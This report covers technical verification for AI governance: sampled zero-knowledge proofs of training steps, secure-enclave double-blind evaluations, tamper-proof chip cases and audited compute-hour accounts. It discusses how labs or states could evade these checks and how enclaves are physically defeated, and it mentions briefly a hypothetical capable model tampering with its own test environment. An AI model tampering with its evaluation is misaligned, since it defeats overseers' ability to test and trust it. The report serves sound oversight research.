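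4. Network taps record fingerprints of the traffic between the lab's servers.
5. The auditor signs the latest record, so that the lab can't change it, and then picks a random step and random values within it.
6. The lab reloads the weights it saved for that step, repeats the computation on its own chips, and proves that the chosen values match both the published roots and the rules of the computation. If the values traveled between servers, they must also match the tap's record.

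The taps are needed because the lab supplies everything else. Without them, the lab could publish a consistent set of fingerprints for a run that never took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* relies on a similar comparison for traffic into and out of a data center.

The auditor never sees the architecture, weights or data. The final proof is about 200 kilobytes. The program that checks the lab's answers is public, so a rival state could examine it.

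The lab can also commit in advance to a limit on total computation. The proof of each step then includes a running total, and the lab can't produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit. If the lab trained for more steps than it declared, the taps would have counted more exchanges between servers than there are steps in the published record.

Undeclared data would show up in random checks. If a lab secretly trained on twice as much data as it had committed to, half of its steps would use items outside the committed set, and seven checks would have a 99% chance of finding one. For the same chance of detecting 10% more data, the auditor would need 49 checks. For 0.1% more, which might be enough to teach a model something specific, it would need about 4,600.

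### Why the proof checks samples

Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. When Llama 3.1 405B processes 2,048 tokens, a single matrix multiplication can produce 33.6 million numbers, each the sum of 16,384 products. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one product and adding it to the sum takes about 90 constraints. Checking the whole multiplication would therefore take about 50 trillion constraints, and a training step contains many hundreds of such multiplications.

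If arithmetic is exact, a verifier can check the matrix product *A* × *B* = *C* by picking a random list of numbers *r*, calculating *A* × (*B* × *r*) and *C* × *r*, and comparing the two. This takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail. But the two calculations add numbers in different orders, so rounding would make the test reject honest work. Earlier systems avoided this by converting the model to whole numbers, but then they proved a different computation from the one the chips had done.

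The June 2026 design therefore proves the chips' arithmetic, including rounding, for only a sample of the results. The lab's chips repeat the whole step at normal speed, outside the proof. The auditor then picks 4,605 of the 33.6 million results, and the proof recalculates only those, which cuts the number of constraints by a factor of about 7,300. If 1% of the results were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 1 in 10^20, but a single wrong result would have only a 0.014% chance of being in the sample. How small a change could still be useful to a cheating lab is an open question.

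The auditor also has to sample the steps, as this example plan for a run of 100,000 steps shows. The times assume 1,024 chips, and the costs assume $2 per chip-hour.

| What the lab has to prove | Time | Cost of each | Number in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row, in one direction | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
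| A full training step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The whole plan would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. But proving a step, even with sampling, would cost 14 times the $1,000 that the lab spends on average to run one, and proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion. Repeating a step on a trusted cluster would be much cheaper, so the main reason to pay for a proof is secrecy.

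Proving a full step may take even more computation, because the estimate covers 2,048 tokens and a step of a frontier run processes millions. Each weight's adjustment is a sum over all of those tokens, so the proof would have to include far longer sums or sample the tokens as well.

The 0.33% is also hard to compare with the 500,000-fold estimate, because a proof of every operation gives a much stronger guarantee than spot checks do. If a lab tampered with the weights in a single step, ten full-step challenges would have a 0.01% chance of including that step. Even 10,000 smaller challenges, each about the weight update of a different step, would cover only a tenth of the steps.

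### What the lab would pay during training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the chips give identical results each time, which the lab needs to reproduce the values it committed to. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips, that part added 1.6% to 8.2%. The overhead grew with the length of the training texts and was highest at 8,192 tokens, so longer texts would probably add more.

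Computing the Merkle roots added another 1.6% to 3.3% in the version the researchers tested, and they aim to reduce this to 0.5% to 1.5% with better software. Large runs also often split each layer among the chips in a server. The available ways of making that repeatable slow communication between the chips by 64% to 89%, and even the method with the smaller slowdown could add 6% to 10% to the time of each step. The researchers think custom software could remove most of this slowdown, but until it exists, the total overhead could exceed 10%.

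Storage is cheap, but it limits how long the auditor can wait before challenging a step. A copy of the 405-billion-parameter model takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, and keeping every step of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. If that run lasts 60 days, the last 100 steps cover less than an hour and a half. To answer a challenge about an earlier step, the lab would have to replay the training from an older checkpoint.

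Hardware errors are a harder problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect chips to make 100 to 1,000 undetected errors in a run of this size. An error in a single value changes the published Merkle root, so when the lab repeats the step correctly, it gets a different root and can't prove anything about the affected results. With 1,000 errors in separate steps, ten full-step challenges would have about a 10% chance of hitting at least one. Such errors also make attribution harder, because there is not yet a reliable test to distinguish them from tampering.

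### What nobody has built yet

The researchers estimate that a deployment-ready proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They expect specialized verification chips to take six to ten years. Their schedule depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of a training step that calculates how to adjust each weight. Nobody has yet done this with the chips' own arithmetic for a complete language model, even a small one with a million parameters. If it can't be done, they say, the protocol will need a new design.

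The taps' records are also hard to match to the lab's. The software that moves data between servers splits and combines it in ways that depend on the software's settings, and has no stable published format. Without an agreed format, an honest lab could fail the comparison after a software update.

The base design also leaves out several common features of frontier training:

- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The lab would also have to commit to which parts of the model process each token, because that depends on the data.
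- **Reinforcement learning.**
- **Training across several data centers**, where different parties may control the links.
- **Traffic between chips inside one server**, which the taps can't see.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add these later without starting over. For reinforcement learning, they would begin with mathematics and coding problems that a program can grade. The lab would commit to the random seeds and grading rules.

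For now, these gaps mean that the design doesn't fit most frontier models. Even when it does fit, a lab could prove every challenged step of pre-training and then teach the model a dangerous skill through reinforcement learning.

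## Secure enclaves for outside evaluations: what attestation can prove

Secure enclaves can protect a lab's secrets with hardware that is already on sale, whereas nobody has yet built the zero-knowledge design for training runs, which would protect them with mathematics. An enclave is a part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter it. Its chip can sign an attestation, which is a statement about the software running inside. A lab could load its model into an enclave, an outside evaluator could load its test questions, and each side would see only the result they had agreed on.

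Labs want to keep their weights secret, while evaluators worry that a lab will train on their questions, deliberately or by accident, and inflate its next score. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data for about half of 31 models. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds that some questions are themselves sensitive, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain such knowledge.

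### A rehearsal with public data

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, tried out such an evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave consisted of an Nvidia H100 graphics chip and an AMD processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud, so neither Anthropic nor the institute owned the machine.

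Each side kept its model or data on its own server, next to a made-up version in the same format. A researcher wrote the test program using the made-up versions and submitted it with rules about its inputs and who would receive the output. Staff on both sides read the program and signed it. The enclave then took in the real model and questions over encrypted connections, ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

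The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. Writing and approving the computation for five questions took the rest.

The pilot focused on this procedure, and Trask and colleagues give no test score. It showed that two organizations could agree on a program without exchanging their data, but not that either would trust an enclave with a real secret. OpenMined concedes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot missed this "central milestone". Harack wrote in April 2026 that the approach "could be applied at scale today", which goes well beyond what the pilot tested.

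### From start-up to result

An evaluation of this kind has six steps:

1. **Measured start-up.** The processor creates a fresh key that encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program.
2. **Signed attestation.** The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the maker built into it at the factory. The maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that the signature comes from a genuine chip. The attestation also contains a random number from the verifier, which rules out an old attestation, and a new public key that belongs to this enclave alone.
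3. **Comparison.** The lab and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. To know which hashes to expect, they build the program from its published source code, or ask somebody they trust to build it, and hash the result.
4. **Release of keys and data.** If every hash matches, each party sends its secrets over a channel that only this enclave can decrypt. The graphics chip produces an attestation of its own. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the graphics chip releases its session keys only after the whole chain of attestations has passed.
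5. **Joint computation.** The enclave decrypts the model and the questions and runs one on the other.
6. **Agreed output.** The program sends out what both sides approved, which might be a single score, and the enclave deletes everything else.

The third step is difficult if the lab's inference code is a trade secret. OpenMined's software lets a party hide parts of its program and checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none that can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then be fairly sure that the hidden code won't copy the questions, without learning how the lab combines the operations.

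### Google's evaluation with real secrets

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first evaluation of this kind in which both sides had confidential material to protect (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which used questions from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own.

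| | 2024 pilot | 2026 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, in place of a private Anthropic model | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller private models |
| Questions | Five rows of a public dataset | Unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 and AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud | Nvidia H100 and Intel processor in Google's cloud |
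| Hidden from the lab | The questions (public anyway) | The questions and the answers |
| Hidden from the evaluator | The weights (public anyway), but not the architecture | The weights and some of the code |
| Who verified the attestation | Microsoft's and Nvidia's services | Google's services |

MLCommons had never shown its questions to any model. AVERI encrypted them, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them.

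Trask and colleagues report in *Double Blind Evals* that the evaluation fell short of the scheme in three respects. Google's model relied on private functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the approved list. Outsiders can't reproduce each build of the operating system exactly, because a build uses Google's private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

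AVERI knew about the private functions and accepted the set-up. It had to trust Google as the owner of the model, the operator of the data center and the verifier of the attestation. The arrangement still gives good protection against an accidental leak, such as a lab's ordinary systems logging the questions and the logs later ending up in training data. It would not have protected the questions as well if Google had been determined to read them.

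The evaluation used a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but enclaves can run larger models. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a test by the policy group Pour Demain in which researchers examined the inner workings of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in enclaves on eight chips. The overhead was 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary inference in an enclave, and most of the difference came from the tools for examining the model. The earlier prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025) used Amazon enclaves without graphics chips. The largest frontier models take up several terabytes, and current enclaves are typically not practical for them, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's summary of a workshop it co-hosted in May.

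Legal agreements and code reviews may be bigger obstacles than the hardware. Trask and colleagues found that they delayed the work more. Standards might shorten both. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards.

### What the signature leaves open

An attestation supports only the claim that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software. It doesn't establish whether the model is safe, which is a question for safety audits.

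The evaluator also can't see which weights the lab loads, so the lab could load a less dangerous model than the one it sells. To prevent this, the test program could hash the weights and include the hash in the result. The lab's public service would then also have to run in enclaves and sign each answer together with a hash of the weights that produced it, so that the evaluator could compare the hashes. Neither trial's report describes such a check. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights.

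The hashes describe the software at start-up. If an administrator can log in afterwards and change it, the attestation no longer describes what is running, which is why enclave software has to disable remote logins. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt at once if a very capable model tried to tamper with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. Detecting such tampering would require continuing to measure the software while it ran, not just at start-up.

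Approved software can also contain mistakes. Meta processes some WhatsApp messages in enclaves built on the same AMD and Nvidia technology as the 2024 pilot. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in that system, eight of which could have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. Meta has very good engineers and paid for an audit, so an evaluation set up in a few weeks would probably have more such problems.

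A standard attestation also doesn't tell the verifier where the chip is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how researchers at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. None reliably ensured that the user's data went to the machine the user had checked. An inspector who has sealed a server therefore needs a record of that server's own key, since a valid signature could come from another genuine chip.

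Finally, a lab can decline the test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Enclaves remove one reason for refusing, the risk to the weights, but an evaluator without legal powers still needs the lab's consent.

### Private jobs on a stranger's machine

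In a decentralized compute network, the secret at risk is usually the buyer's prompt, which a provider could copy without any re-run revealing it.

With an enclave, the buyer's software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The provider supplies the chip and the electricity but sees only encrypted data. EigenAI's verifiers already work this way.

The attestation can also replace a second run as evidence that the provider used the right model. It adds an overhead of 5% to 7%, which costs far less than paying two providers for the same job. It works for private models too, if the owner is willing to send the weights to a stranger's enclave.

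However, the consumer graphics cards that volunteers brought to INTELLECT-2 don't have this feature, so a network that requires it has to exclude them. The provider also keeps the machine at home or in its own racks, where nobody else is watching. Breaking into the enclave would hardly be worth it for a single cheap job, but a provider that succeeded could read every later prompt and pass off a smaller model as the one requested until somebody noticed. Occasionally re-running jobs that aren't confidential would guard against the smaller model, but wouldn't stop the provider from reading prompts. A buyer with medical records or trade secrets would do better to choose a provider in a guarded data center.

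### The maker, the software and the holder

Every use of an enclave relies on three parties: the company that made the chip, whoever wrote its software, and whoever has the machine.

**The chip maker** keeps the keys that certify genuine chips. If those keys leaked, or the maker misused them, an attestation would prove nothing. In the 2026 evaluation, Intel and Nvidia had no obvious interest in the score. A regulator might disagree, since Nvidia sells chips to the labs it would be vouching for. Google designs its own AI chips, so if it ran a test on them, the chip maker and the lab would be the same company.

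**The firmware** is the lowest layer of software, and outsiders can't rebuild it because Intel and AMD keep the source code secret. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because the user already has to trust the same company for the signature, an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim since every customer gets the same firmware, and a verifier can reject outdated versions. This is a good argument for a company among thousands of customers, but a weaker one for a state that fears a hidden weakness in every copy.

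Enclaves exist to protect customers from their cloud company, so who holds the machine was supposed to matter least. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams, including De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) in *DDRop*, showed that people with physical access to a server could use cheap equipment to defeat Intel's and AMD's current enclaves and in some cases forge attestations. One of the 2025 findings also undermined attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that Intel and AMD replied to the 2025 findings by saying their products aren't designed to withstand physical access, and Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms this.

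The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to withstand. The makers' decision to treat physical attacks as out of scope is tolerable for an ordinary cloud customer, because an attacker would first have to get past the cloud company's guards. But a prover that owns the building employs the guards, so it could tamper with a server for months and then present the server's attestation as evidence in its own favor. Current Nvidia enclaves also keep the weights unencrypted in the graphics chip's memory and rely on access controls to protect them, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a study of model theft.

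### Three uses, with falling confidence

| Use | Who might cheat | Who holds the machine | Could the chip maker be partial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lab's weights from an evaluator | The evaluator | The lab or a cloud company | Hardly |
| Assuring a regulator about a lab | The lab | The lab or a cloud company | Possibly, as the lab's supplier |
| Assuring one state about another | The state under inspection, or the inspecting state | The state under inspection | Yes, if it is subject to either state |

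Enclaves are best suited to **protecting the weights**. The evaluator works remotely, so it can't use the physical attacks. It could steal the weights only through a software flaw or through the output, and the output can be tiny. A list of 1,000 right-or-wrong marks is 125 bytes. The weights of a model the size of INTELLECT-2 take up 62 gigabytes, so extracting them would take about 500 million such lists. More information gets out if the evaluator receives full answers, as AVERI did, though a paying customer can get answers too.

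The evaluator's questions are less safe than the lab's weights when the lab or its parent company runs the data center. Hosting the enclave with a cloud company that has no stake in the model, as in the 2024 pilot, largely fixes this.

**Assuring a regulator** is harder, because the lab under suspicion may have the machine in its possession. A forged attestation could show that an approved model had passed a required test it never took. The price of the equipment needed for the forgery won't deter a lab if skipping the test is worth a billion dollars to it.

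Other things might deter a lab from tampering. Several skilled employees would have to keep the secret, and any of them could report it. If caught, the lab would have trouble explaining itself because nobody tampers with a sealed server by accident, so the attribution problem is smaller here than with a mismatch in a re-run. A regulator could raise the risk of exposure by requiring that the tests run in a cloud the lab doesn't own, inspecting servers without notice, and re-running a sample of the attested work on the regulator's own machine. The regulator would still learn nothing about what the lab's other chips were doing.

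When the goal is **assuring a rival state**, none of the three kinds of trust holds. The state under inspection holds the machine and has intelligence services that could attack it. Its rival can't inspect the firmware. The chip maker is probably subject to one of the two governments, which could order it to certify a false key or build in a backdoor for reading the other side's secrets. Even if that government never did so, the other couldn't be sure.

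Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to bet on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside a data center the adversary controls are unlikely to be enough on their own. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any verification method built into AI chips, and warn that states may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

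### Guarding the machine

The quickest remedy is to keep the prover away from the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests starting with locks, tamper-evident seals, cameras and simple sensors, which could wipe the machine's memory after unauthorized access. All of these are available now.

Guards are affordable for a small site. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, counting holidays. Two states with one post each would need ten people, who would cost $1.5 million a year at $150,000 each. But a frontier data center has thousands of servers, and technicians open some of them every day to replace faulty parts. Someone from the other state would have to witness each repair.

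Harack therefore proposes to guard only a small neutral data center, which would check the prover's data against earlier commitments, much as Shavit's trusted cluster would. Both sides would oversee the machines, and the verifier's tests would stay secret from the prover. This protects the checking stage well, but the verifier must also trust that the commitments describe what the prover's chips actually did. If enclaves in the prover's own building produce those commitments, the verifier is again relying on hardware that the prover holds.

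### An open processor in a sealed case

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which would put each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a tamper-proof case with a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the case would pass through this processor, which could encrypt and sign it. Processors in different cases could combine their records, so a state could show that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation without revealing the exact figure.

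If someone tries to open the case, a separate system erases the secret keys, including the one that signs claims. It can also permanently disable the AI chip. The tamper sensors have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger them remotely.

FlexHEG addresses each of the three kinds of trust. The case protects against tampering by the holder. The guarantee processor's design and software would be public, so both sides could examine them. Since a factory could still build something other than the published design, the states would oversee production and take some finished chips apart to compare them with the plans. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved problem because nobody has a reliable way to confirm at scale that a scan of a chip's layout matches its design files.

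Besides reporting, the processor could be set by its owners to block forbidden work and to stop the AI chip unless it receives a regular update, for example every three months. Any change to the rules would require the signatures of several states. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could be abused. A state might also hesitate to build its economy on chips that need a rival's signature to keep running. A version that only verifies would be easier to accept.

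In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues estimated that the technology's protocols and very high standard of physical security could take several years to develop. An early version could be ready sooner if it combined existing enclaves with a custom network card that acts as the guarantee processor for a whole server, but it would be less secure.

The cost depends mostly on how many chips need a case. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, every 1% the case adds to a chip's price comes to $30 million. If false alarms disabled one chip in a thousand each year, the site would lose 100 chips, worth $3 million. Technicians also couldn't repair anything inside a case without setting off the erasure, so a faulty memory module might mean replacing the whole unit.

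### Two devices from two supply chains

If neither side trusts chips made by the other, each could supply a guarantee processor from its own factories. Both processors would monitor the same work, and the verifier would accept a report only if both signed it. To forge a report, the prover would have to defeat a device that its rival had designed and built.

Using both a prover's device and a verifier's device makes false reports less likely but leaks more likely. Suppose each device has an independent 10% chance of containing a hidden weakness. Both would have one in only 1% of cases, so a false report would rarely get through. But at least one would have a weakness in 19% of cases, and one weak device is enough to leak secrets if it has access to all the data. The verifier's device should therefore receive as little data as possible, perhaps only hashes, and send its reports out through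 the prover's device, which can check their length and format.

Using two devices also requires two design teams and two production lines, and it doubles the number of parts that can fail. Development may take about as long as the six to ten years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for specialized verification chips. The two rival versions would also have to agree on every signed record. Some network tap designs are meant to avoid this work by using no processor that both sides must trust.

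## Verified compute allocation disclosures: an account of a lab's chip-hours

An enclave can show what ran inside it, but a lab could run a test honestly on eight chips while 100,000 others did something else. Compute accounting is meant to cover those others. The lab declares every job, with the number of chips it used and for how long. A verifier then checks that the declared jobs and the idle time add up to all the work the chips could have done:

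number of chips × hours in the period = declared chip-hours + idle chip-hours

A lab with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available over 14 days (336 hours). If it declares jobs totaling 29 million chip-hours and shows that its chips were idle for another 2.4 million, it still has to explain the remaining 2.2 million.

Decentralized compute networks have never needed to account for all of a provider's chip-hours, because they pay per job and their buyers don't care what else the provider's machines do. But a regulator that has limited some kind of work cares most about the hours missing from a lab's declaration, because a lab would leave out a forbidden job.

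### Why rules on development need an account

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026). It proposes that labs publish regular reports of how much of their computing power goes to AI research, to safety research and to customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. The aim is "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

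Lifland argues that almost every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs these accounts, including rules that don't mention computing power. Suppose a lab may not use a new model in its own research for 60 days. An inspector has to know that none of the lab's internal jobs ran the model, that no outside customer used it for AI research and passed the results back, and that no chips are missing from the lab's records. A rule that requires safety monitoring also depends on a complete record of the chips, since a lab could switch the monitoring off on hidden ones.

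The auditors therefore have to establish that they can see all the computing the lab uses, and that the lab used it as it says. This argument is convincing for rules on how labs develop models, but weaker for rules on finished products, which an evaluator can often test directly.

### Logging, converting and sorting

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a lab would draw up the account. It would first log every job in a database, with the chip type, the time and the chip-hours. The other details depend on the job:

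- **Research:** the owner, the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started.
- **Customer requests:** the customer's key, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the text later feeds into training. The log also includes the conversation, unless the lab has agreed not to keep it.
- **Internal use of models:** much the same, with links to any research jobs that the model launched.
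- **Monitoring:** the model and the jobs it monitors.

The links let an auditor trace a large experiment back to the agent that launched it, even if no staff member started it directly.

The lab then converts the hours of different chips into one unit, such as the hours of an Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio can change the result. Suppose a lab uses 40,000 older chips to serve customers and 24,000 newer ones for research. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 older ones, research takes 60% of the total. If the newer chips are actually three times as fast at that research, its share is about 64%. No single ratio is right for every job, because chips also differ in memory and in the number formats they handle quickly.

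Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes doing experiments to improve algorithms, preparing training data, training stronger models, and running models to support any of these.

Finally, the lab estimates its idle time from spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented lab. The table applies their percentages to 100,000 chips over 14 days and also shows their split for a lab that has moved most of its computing away from capabilities work.

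| Use | Share | Chip-hours | Share after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 21.5 million | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 0.7 million | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 6.4 million | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 1.3 million | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 1.3 million | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 2.4 million | 7% |

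Hours reported as idle deserve particular suspicion, because a lab could make any account balance by calling the missing hours idle, and an idle chip leaves no code, data or output to inspect. Physical measurements could help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that the current a graphics chip drew could distinguish training from idling and inference.

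A lab could also overstate the hours of a permitted job and use the difference for something else. To detect this, the auditor needs to know how long the job should have taken. Baker and colleagues list that estimate among the open research problems for compute accounting. The auditor could measure it directly by re-running part of the job on the same type of chip, which is also the networks' main verification tool.

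### Thirty projects drawn at random

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the account every two weeks. Each disclosure would include the split, the method, the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample (for example, 30) of the projects the lab had classed as non-capabilities work.

The sample is weighted by computing power, so a project that uses a tenth of the pool has a one-in-ten chance of being picked at each draw. A lab therefore can't hide one large project among hundreds of small ones.

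Suppose non-capabilities research takes 11% of the lab's computing, as in the last column of the table, and the lab has hidden capabilities work in that category worth 1% of its total, or 1,000 chips running throughout. That work makes up an eleventh of the pool, so 30 draws have a 94% chance of including some of it.

But a reader sees only the lab's description of each project. If readers recognized one in ten false descriptions, the chance of exposing the lab would fall to about 24%. Sampling more projects would help less than letting the auditor read the code and question the researchers.

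### Who is liable for a false figure

Dean and Larsen want labs to publish the figures where misreporting has consequences. They would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under California's SB 53, whose fines are small for a large lab. They would move the figures into financial disclosures or a law with stronger penalties as soon as possible. They expect that a chief executive and board who faced real liability would order a good deal of internal checking.

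Three risks would remain: executives could lie, employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge, or the lab could follow the wording of the rules while defeating their purpose. To limit the last risk, Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to state that the lab has not moved work to outside computers or misclassified capabilities work.

Financial filings don't yet contain much of this information. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) points out that the company had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, or disclosed how much it pays each of them. Strauss and O'Reilly want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ask for more information. The contracts would also help a compute auditor, because they would give a figure for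 rented capacity that doesn't come from the lab's own log.

Securities law protects investors, however, and investors may not care whether a lab used 4% of its chips for safety or for something else. A law specifically against false compute reports would avoid arguments about whether the error mattered to shareholders.

### From a basic account to a 6% error

Dean and Larsen say their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A lab that voluntarily publishes how it splits its compute has only a modest reason to falsify the figures. Once a rule limits capabilities work, the lab has a stronger reason to cheat, because every misclassified chip-hour gives it a research advantage over its competitors.

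They identify seven kinds of attack. Five affect the records on their way from the chips to the database, and the other two are using outside computers and misclassifying capabilities work. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under strong pressure. This is an estimate for a system that nobody has run yet, and Larsen and Dean (2026), introducing the proposal on the group's blog, say they are "not very confident in any given detail".

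To keep the error that small, each weakness could add only a little to it, and the conversion ratio in the example above moved the result by four percentage points on its own. The auditor would need a count of the chips from a source other than the lab and a log that the lab can't edit later, which a daily Merkle root could provide. The auditor would also need a record of the computing and AI services the lab buys from others, because a lab that pays for a competitor's model to do its research uses none of its own chips for that work.

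### What 6% amounts to

If the error is 6% of all the lab's computing, it comes to about 2 million chip-hours in 14 days for a lab with 100,000 chips. That equals 6,000 chips running throughout. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's top speed, those chips would perform

2.016 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

Four such periods give 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A lab could therefore train a model above that threshold in eight weeks without exceeding the margin of error.

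Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 16 months. But the margin grows with the size of the lab, while the legal thresholds are fixed. For a lab with a million chips, 6% would be enough to pass the EU's threshold in five days and California's in about seven weeks. In 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed an international ban on training above 10^24 operations, and even the smaller lab could exceed that limit within five days.

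This worst case assumes the lab uses all the chip-hours covered by the error for one training run. Honest mistakes would be spread over thousands of jobs and would not give anyone a block of 6,000 linked chips. Spread-out hours could still be useful for generating reinforcement-learning data, as they were in INTELLECT-2.

The same margin of error is less of a problem for a limit on capabilities work. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by about a year. With an error of six percentage points, a lab that appeared to meet the cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than allowed. That would weaken the rule, but 21% is still less than a third of the 66% in the example. The accounts might therefore be accurate enough to confirm a deep cut in capabilities work, though not to enforce a fixed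 limit on a single training run.

### What counts toward a threshold

A legal threshold applies to one model, however many jobs and months its training took, whereas a disclosure covers everything the lab did in two weeks. To apply the threshold, an auditor would have to add up the compute used by all the jobs that contributed to the model. The links in the log would help, if the law made clear which jobs to include.

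Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that such ambiguities create loopholes. These loopholes could be large. In INTELLECT-2's training, generating the practice answers took about four and a half times as much computation as updating the weights. If a frontier run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations had the same proportions, a rule that counted only the updates would put it at 2 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold.

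Counting too much compute can also do harm. If the compute used for safety tests counted toward a threshold, a lab close to that threshold would have a reason to skip the tests. Casper and colleagues want standards that don't discourage responsible risk management.

Developers could also split a large job into smaller ones to stay below a limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine how a cloud company could detect this and are fairly optimistic. Their approach relies on what the company can observe about its customers, so someone else would have to monitor a lab that owns its data centers.

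### Sorting research by purpose

An auditor could confirm a lab's account of every chip-hour and still not know how much of the work made AI more capable. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it refuse dangerous requests more consistently, but it will probably also make the model better at writing software. Commitments, re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs can help confirm what the lab ran, but they can't determine whether the experiment was safety research.

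The technical literature mostly does not address which work a regulator should allow. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, for instance, covers the evidence of what ran but not this question.

Dean and Larsen apply a strict rule that counts work as capabilities work if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. This settles the instruction-following example, but the rule is harder to apply to a tool for examining a model's internal state. Such a tool may begin as safety research and later help engineers find out why their training runs fail. That effect may become clear only after the lab has published the account.

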